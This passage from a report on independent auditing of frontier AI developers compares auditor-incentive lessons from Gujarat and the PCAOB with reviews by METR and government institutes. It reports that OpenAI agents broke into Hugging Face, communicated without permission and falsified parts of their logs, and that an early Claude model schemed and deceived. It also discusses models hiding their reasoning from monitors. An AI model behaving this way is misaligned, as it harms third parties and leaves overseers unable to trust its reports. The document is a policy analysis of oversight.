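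Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a material change. If every small edit suspended the certificate, customers would learn to ignore suspensions. A developer allowed to decide which changes are material would have an obvious reason to call its own minor. A sensible contract would name specific triggers, such as a new model, a new tool or a weaker filter against weapons, and let the auditor decide unclear cases. The auditor would then need automatic notice of every change, including those the developer considers too small to mention.

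## Keeping the auditor independent

Even with a good contract and full access, an auditor may have reasons to be lenient with a developer. Suppose an audit firm discovers that nobody reviewed 40 changes to a chatbot's safety filters. The developer chose the firm, pays its fee and will choose an auditor again next year. Even honest partners at the firm might persuade themselves that the changes were minor. Brundage and colleagues want the fee to be independent of the findings, but they acknowledge that this isn't enough, because the auditor can still hope for more work.

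An audit firm is more tempted to report favourably if it also designed the review procedure, since a bad report would mean criticising its own work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt.

AI auditors usually get inside access to a frontier model because its developer invited them, so they could lose access to the next one if their report is harsh. This puts pressure even on a nonprofit that takes no money from developers. Auditors may also need the developer's consent to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and companies sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was. An auditor under such a contract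 could find a serious fault and be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

Desai points out that the White House Accord neither defines independence nor explains how to handle conflicts of interest. Two signatories could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, and someone else to review the quality of their work. Desai sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules, but anyone can check the objection against the published accord.

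### The Gujarat experiment

The most useful evidence on how to change an auditor's incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study,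 cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
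3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

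#### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Auditors appear to have invented figures low enough to be legal but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

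The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement came mostly from changing the incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, with most of the reduction in water pollution. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

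The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues explain that accurate audits changed a plant's behaviour when the regulator was likely to act on them. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or lost their electricity in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with less than 10 per cent for plants just over the limit.

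The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the results might weaken over time if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

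#### What could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay into a fund that pays auditors enough to do a thorough audit.

Random assignment would be much harder with AI audits. The Gujarat experiment could draw on dozens of audit firms in its first year, and they all took the same standard measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise. A random draw might send experts on deceptive models to audit a company's protections against biological weapons. It would make more sense for a third party to choose among the auditors qualified for each job. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn how a client works.

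Repeat checks should work well for tests of a model, provided the developer keeps a copy of the version the auditor tested. They work less well for judgements, such as whether a safety officer has enough authority, because two honest auditors may disagree. For the same reason, a bonus for agreeing with the checker could encourage auditors to write whatever they expect the checker to write.

Random checks are also a weaker deterrent when each auditor does only a few audits. In Gujarat, an auditor who invented readings at 15 plants, with a one-in-five chance of a repeat check at each, had a 96 per cent chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, someone auditing AI systems for two clients would have only a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²). To reach 96 per cent, the checkers would have to repeat four audits out of five.

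Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but nobody has a comparable power under the White House Accord. More honest audits might therefore inform directors better without changing how a company acts.

### What financial auditing shows

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also choose and pay their auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress restricted which other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors' work.

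PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of each firm's audits and record a serious deficiency when the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. A deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte. The table gives the combined rate of serious deficiencies for the four largest firms, using figures from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

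| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. The rate for all firms that the PCAOB inspected was 39 per cent in 2024. In 2025 inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These auditors are licensed professionals with detailed standards and decades of experience, so it would be optimistic to expect the first AI auditors to do careful work without inspections.

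#### A suspiciously good year

The sharp improvement in 2025 may be real. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's own view, treats it as a sign that firms are fixing earlier problems.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests another explanation, that the PCAOB was lenient with the largest firms. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 in a single year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB had dated its previous reports on the four firms the same day, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks. The article suggests that some firms may have persuaded the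 board to remove findings from the drafts.

The article describes this as speculation. Inspectors had not stopped looking for serious deficiencies, since they still found them in about a third of the audits by BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms. The rate could also have fallen because inspectors selected different audits. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the law keeps the draft reports confidential.

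The PCAOB also brought fewer disciplinary actions in 2025, 37 compared with 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). A government that sets up an inspector for AI auditors should therefore protect the inspector's budget and board from sudden changes, because otherwise it will be unclear whether a low deficiency rate reflects better audits or weaker inspection.

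### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees, shareholdings and contract terms | Hidden conflicts of interest | The conflict remains |
| Rotation of auditors | Relationships that become too comfortable | Each new auditor has to learn the company from scratch |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors | The auditor's incentives stay the same |
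| Pooled funding | Dependence on a client's fees | A company that still chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Few auditors are qualified |
| Legal protection for researchers | Dependence on the developer's permission | Researchers see only what customers can see |
| A body that inspects auditors | Careless or biased work that nobody rechecks | It needs expert staff and its own independence |

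Accreditation and rotation look weakest on their own, because Gujarat's old system had both and still didn't keep auditors independent. A reputation for leniency still helps an auditor who must leave a plant after three years win the next client. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation in the United States, but Congress did not adopt it.

Some rules from financial auditing need adjusting for AI. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. An AI auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House Accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 per cent from every client. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Many experts on frontier AI also own shares in its developers, and excluding them all could leave too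 few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People who recently left the company could still answer narrow technical questions for the team.

Pooled money could come from a levy on developers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or insurers. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but less reason to care about harm their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular source, but want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The six companies are due to hire their own auditors by the same date under the accord's timetable.

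Legal protection helps researchers who test a system without the developer's permission. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a company notices when a criminal splits a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts. Asking for permission could spoil the test, because the company might treat those accounts differently. But testing without permission may break the terms of service, and the company could close the accounts or sue. A legal "safe harbour" would protect researchers who follow good practice. Brundage and colleagues would make this protection conditional, so that it doesn't excuse careless work that harms someone.

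For the next few years, the most practical combination is probably to pay auditors centrally, have a third party choose among qualified ones, and have a second team recheck most of their work. Safe harbours would add some scrutiny whose timing developers can't control.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

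Such a body could collect fees from all its members and assign the auditors itself, which would copy two parts of the Gujarat experiment. It could probably also hire experts and update its tests faster than a government agency.

FINRA is a less reassuring model if the companies copy only its self-regulation. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, the SEC oversees it, and its board has more public members than industry ones. A voluntary association of AI developers would have none of these protections. Its largest members would provide most of the money and could threaten to leave. Even with its protections, FINRA missed warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth billions of dollars, as a committee of its own board found in 2009.

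Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools include agreed measurements, ways to tell outsiders about failed tests, and a duty to fix the faults. Bogen was talking about outside testing in general, but her criticism applies to this plan too. Rubio-Licht argues that a company that fails should have to make the model safe or not release it. A standards body could make this a membership rule, but companies could avoid it by resigning unless the law required membership.

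Elon Musk has suggested that developers test each other's models instead. Rivals have the expertise and would not depend on the developer for fees. But they could gain from delaying a competitor's launch, or they could agree to test one another leniently.

### Anthropic's rules as a test case

Anthropic has written unusually detailed rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the arrangement as an experiment.

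#### When a review is required

An external review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

The first condition is hard to meet, because a model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that point. The second condition is harder for management to avoid, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report is heavily redacted.

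The trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, at any time. This is the more important safeguard because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's assessment of its own model. But the trust may have to accept a private review, from which the public would learn nothing.

#### Who the reviewers are

Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the trust must approve the selection. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

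The rule on income is much looser. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 80 per cent of its income from AI developers might qualify, although it would have a lot to lose from a harsh review. The rules on external review don't specify who pays for it.

The trustees can reject an auditor who is friendly to Anthropic, but they can't choose one themselves, and Anthropic can propose another. They would have more control if Anthropic had to let them choose from several qualified candidates. They could also lose the power to reject auditors, because the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent. The trust's right to elect most of the directors provides some protection against this.

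#### What Anthropic may hide

Anthropic may redact the public report to comply with the law or to protect its intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, and the policy allows other reasons too. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it.

The reviewers see much more. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and the risk of a leak is not a sufficient reason. However, it can divide the report among several reviewers, so perhaps none of them will see the whole argument.

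The reviewers then assess Anthropic's reasoning and its redactions, including whether the public version leaves out anything important to their disagreements with the company. They must not disclose confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This largely solves the problem of needing a developer's consent, although the policy doesn't provide an arbitrator for disputes about what is confidential.

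The timing is less satisfactory. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic then asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so a reviewer could publish a damning assessment of a model that people are already using. Anthropic says it will try to complete external reviews before the board and trust consider a report, and may later make this a requirement.

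About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound. The policy does not explicitly give the trust a say in who carries out the review.

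## What outside reviews of AI developers have found

Outsiders have tested many frontier models and reviewed some of the documents that developers use to justify releasing them. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full governance audit of a leading developer.

The most detailed published reviews come from METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It does accept free use of their models for its research.

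### OpenAI's open-weight tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, retrain and run without OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could not recall the model once it was out, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its researchers retrained the model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, then tested the result. METR (2025) and other outside experts reviewed their method.

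METR read a draft of OpenAI's paper, along with a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on an earlier model, and then questioned the researchers. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days.

METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a new model's result on that test could determine whether OpenAI classed it as dangerous. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran the test on all the models. It counted nine recommendations as adopted, although METR's tally adds up to eight. OpenAI also listed the recommendations it had rejected, which lets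 readers judge its choices.

OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" capability level. METR could not check this conclusion because OpenAI would not tell it what score counted as High. The company first described a holistic judgement, then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR therefore knew that the tests had improved, but not what result would have stopped the release. It suggested that developers show their thresholds to outside reviewers before testing starts.

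### Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first review for Anthropic concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which it had already released. The work took from 20 August to late October, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample test data.

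METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed and invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's, which is reassuring, but one interview would not satisfy an auditor checking whether staff agree.

One question on the list led to a correction that someone reading only the published report could not have prompted. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model trained to avoid such reasoning may simply stop writing it down. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4's training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised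 its report.

METR raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in its earlier draft, and 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones in the final version. It agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its safety tests as tests.

A second review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, reached a similar conclusion with more reservations. METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed and thought there might be more. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about a model in use, but it isn't available to people deciding whether to release one.

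#### A survey of 16 employees

METR's third review covered one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that its abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

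The main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

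Five of the 16 people asked initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the result. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

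METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, so its agreement does not mean that the company had proved its case.

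### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not pay for the work but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators had expected to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all.

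The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were easy to spot, but auditors can no longer assume that an agent's log is an accurate record of what it did.

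The two sides had agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test they were taking. They excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its plans for repairs, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore did not examine why the evaluation continued after staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, which would have been central to a governance audit.

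The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They also could not question the model most involved in the attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

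#### How independent was it?

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the investigators' report, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important. They stated that it had not, except where noted in the text. They also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

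A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation* argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and decides whether to invite METR again. This goes too far, since the investigators described serious misconduct by OpenAI's models and detailed the limits of their own work, and OpenAI gave them more data when they complained. But the commenter is right that OpenAI controls the next invitation, and the investigators admitted that this was on their minds.

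Curi also reports a concern that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies say such ties are hard to avoid because the research community is small.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside inquiry informed the company's analysis and that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings. METR wants investigations of the worst incidents to go further, with outsiders leading or reviewing them, running the models involved and analysing their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,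 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers fund both, so neither relies on developers' fees, but both need developers' cooperation.

Their first joint test, in 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes examined its skills in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to defeat its safeguards, and in most cases succeeded using publicly known methods. They published the results in November, about a month after Anthropic released the model, and cautioned that their time had been limited. Neither Anthropic nor the institutes reported that the findings had delayed the release.

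Later tests led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that many of these reports had led to changes. Although these accounts come from OpenAI, the faults were specific and the testers could contradict a false claim.

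CAISI's coverage grew in May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs. Soon afterwards, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders may therefore know that CAISI tested a model without knowing what it found.

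CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that its duties have no basis in legislation, so an administration can change them easily. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester in that position could come under pressure to clear a model the president favours or to fault one from a company he dislikes.

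#### The order against Anthropic

The American government has affected model releases more through orders than through published tests. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from using Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by suspending access to both, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Officials were worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to a report carried by the television station KQ2. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its most advanced model only to government-approved partners.

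The department lifted the order on 30 June. Johnson reports for CyberScoop that Anthropic had agreed to add new safeguards, including classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests). Outside pressure therefore changed a frontier model within three weeks. But the government used an export control and, unlike in an audit, nobody had agreed on criteria beforehand, so Anthropic could not have known what it had to pass.

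### Apollo, certificates and the accord's auditors

In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic's own testers had seen similar behaviour, which the company attributed largely to a training fault that it had since mostly fixed. Anthropic released a later version that May. This is the clearest published case of an outside tester opposing a release, but because Anthropic had seen the problem too, it is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed what the company did.

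AVERI's double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also a test of a model, and had no known effect on a release.

The nearest thing to a completed governance audit is Anthropic's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, announced in January 2025. Schellman, which Desai heads, certified the company's AI management system, but only the certificate is public, not the findings. WilmerHale's 2024 review of OpenAI covered only the events around Sam Altman's dismissal.

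No accounting firm appears to have published an assurance report on a frontier developer's safety work. As of the first week of December, none of the six signatories of the White House Accord appeared to have publicly named its external auditor. Stan's account of the end-of-year deadline doesn't name one either.

### Why developers limit access

Developers usually say they withhold information because it could help criminals or competitors. Both can be good reasons. Anthropic removed details of its training methods from the 2025 sabotage report, and METR, which had read the full text, agreed that competitors could have benefited from them. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut. Readers therefore had to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, about what was missing.

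This arrangement doesn't work if the reviewer can't see the material or can't discuss it. OpenAI did not show METR its danger thresholds. It also made METR delete a passage about those thresholds that compared the draft and final versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss paper, saying drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI's account had developed. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. Their private report had contained more than 100.

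METR accepts that a company should be able to check a review for confidential information. Anthropic went further in spring 2026 by keeping the right to veto publication of METR's review of the research-automation claim. It did not use the veto, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. In future, METR wants the company to be able to redact reviews but not block them.

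Outside reviewers often lack time as well as information. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. It called this relatively short and said that more effort might draw out greater abilities. Dario Amodei's plan to place evaluators permanently inside Anthropic would solve that problem. But Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every few months would reduce this risk, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

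### Effects on releases

| Review | What kind it was | When it took place | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the gpt-oss tests | Review of a document | Before release | Better tests; the release went ahead |
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review of a document | After release | Anthropic corrected its report |
| METR on Opus 4.6, sabotage | Review of a document | After release | Anthropic prepared a revised report |
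| METR on Opus 4.6, automated research | Review of a document | After release | METR expected a correction |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Test of model behaviour, using records | After the breach | Informed OpenAI's analysis |
| UK and US institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Test of a model | Before release | None reported |
| CAISI and UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards | Test of models and products | Partly before release | OpenAI fixed faults |
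| Apollo on early Opus 4 | Test of a model | Before release | Anthropic released a later version |
| Schellman on Anthropic | Governance audit with unpublished findings | Not tied to a release | None known |

None of these reviews is known to have led a developer to cancel a release. Reviewers of Anthropic's reports could not have done so, because the models were already public. Private advice may have led to unannounced delays of other models. In the published record, outsiders have mostly improved tests, safeguards and documents. The best-known cancellation, of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed OpenAI's own tests.

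A favourable review can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025 METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. Eleven months later, newer OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The breach does not prove METR wrong about GPT-5, but it shows that METR's conclusion was a poor guide to OpenAI as a whole.

Outside reviews can also miss problems in the parts they don't cover. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report left out the sections on chemical and biological weapons. In its next report, in August, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, and it raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR had criticised the evidence for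 the lower estimate, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable in the meantime, so the change can't be attributed to METR's review alone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared, and Mowshowitz urged the Trust to request one next time.

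## Approval by the organisation that uses the system

The reviews described so far examined developers and their models. A hospital, bank or government office that buys a model still has to decide whether the model is good enough for the buyer's purpose when its own staff use it. The developer can't make that decision, because it doesn't know the buyer's patients, customers or working conditions well enough.

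### Why the developer's approval is not enough

Suppose a developer sells an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the developer's tests, the alarm catches 80 per cent of patients with sepsis and goes off wrongly for 10 per cent of patients without it. At a city hospital, 50 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The alarm catches 40 of them but also goes off for 95 patients who don't have it, so about 30 per cent of the alarms are correct.

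At a smaller hospital with healthier patients, only 10 in 1,000 have sepsis. The alarm catches 8 of them and goes off wrongly for 99 other patients, so about 7 per cent of the alarms are real. Nurses there will probably start to ignore it. The alarm is useful only at the first hospital, even though the developer's figures were correct at both.

In practice the 80 and 10 per cent would change too. One hospital may run a blood test on every arrival, while another orders it only when a doctor suspects an infection, so the same result means something different at each. The score's purpose can also change. A hospital might buy it to decide whom a doctor sees first, then start using it to decide who gets a bed.

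### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, also supplies a model that predicts sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed coefficients, so a given fact about a patient carried the same weight at every hospital.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. They compared the model's scores for patients at the university's hospital with records of which patients had developed sepsis. The model was much less accurate than Epic had reported. It missed most of the patients with sepsis and still produced many alerts. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. If so, a hospital could not rely on Epic's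 accuracy figures and had to check the model itself after tuning it.

Other hospitals got very different results. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that read only the study with the highest AUC could have bought a model that did worse than chance on its own patients.

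The same paper points out that many researchers judge such models patient by patient, for example by each patient's highest score. This can make a model look better than it is. If the score jumps an hour after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the patient counts as correctly identified, although the alarm came too late to help. A hospital running its own test should count only the alarms that came early enough to be useful.

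In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This was a clear improvement, but the results still varied a lot between institutions, and staff had to deal with many false alarms. The researchers advise every hospital that uses the model to test it locally, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some alerts.

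They also note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them internally. But in a 2023 national survey, most hospitals using predictive models said they had checked accuracy on their own data, though fewer had checked for bias, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs*. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have done these checks. The survey didn't measure how good the checks were, so a hospital that had looked at 30 records could answer yes.

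### From inventory to withdrawal

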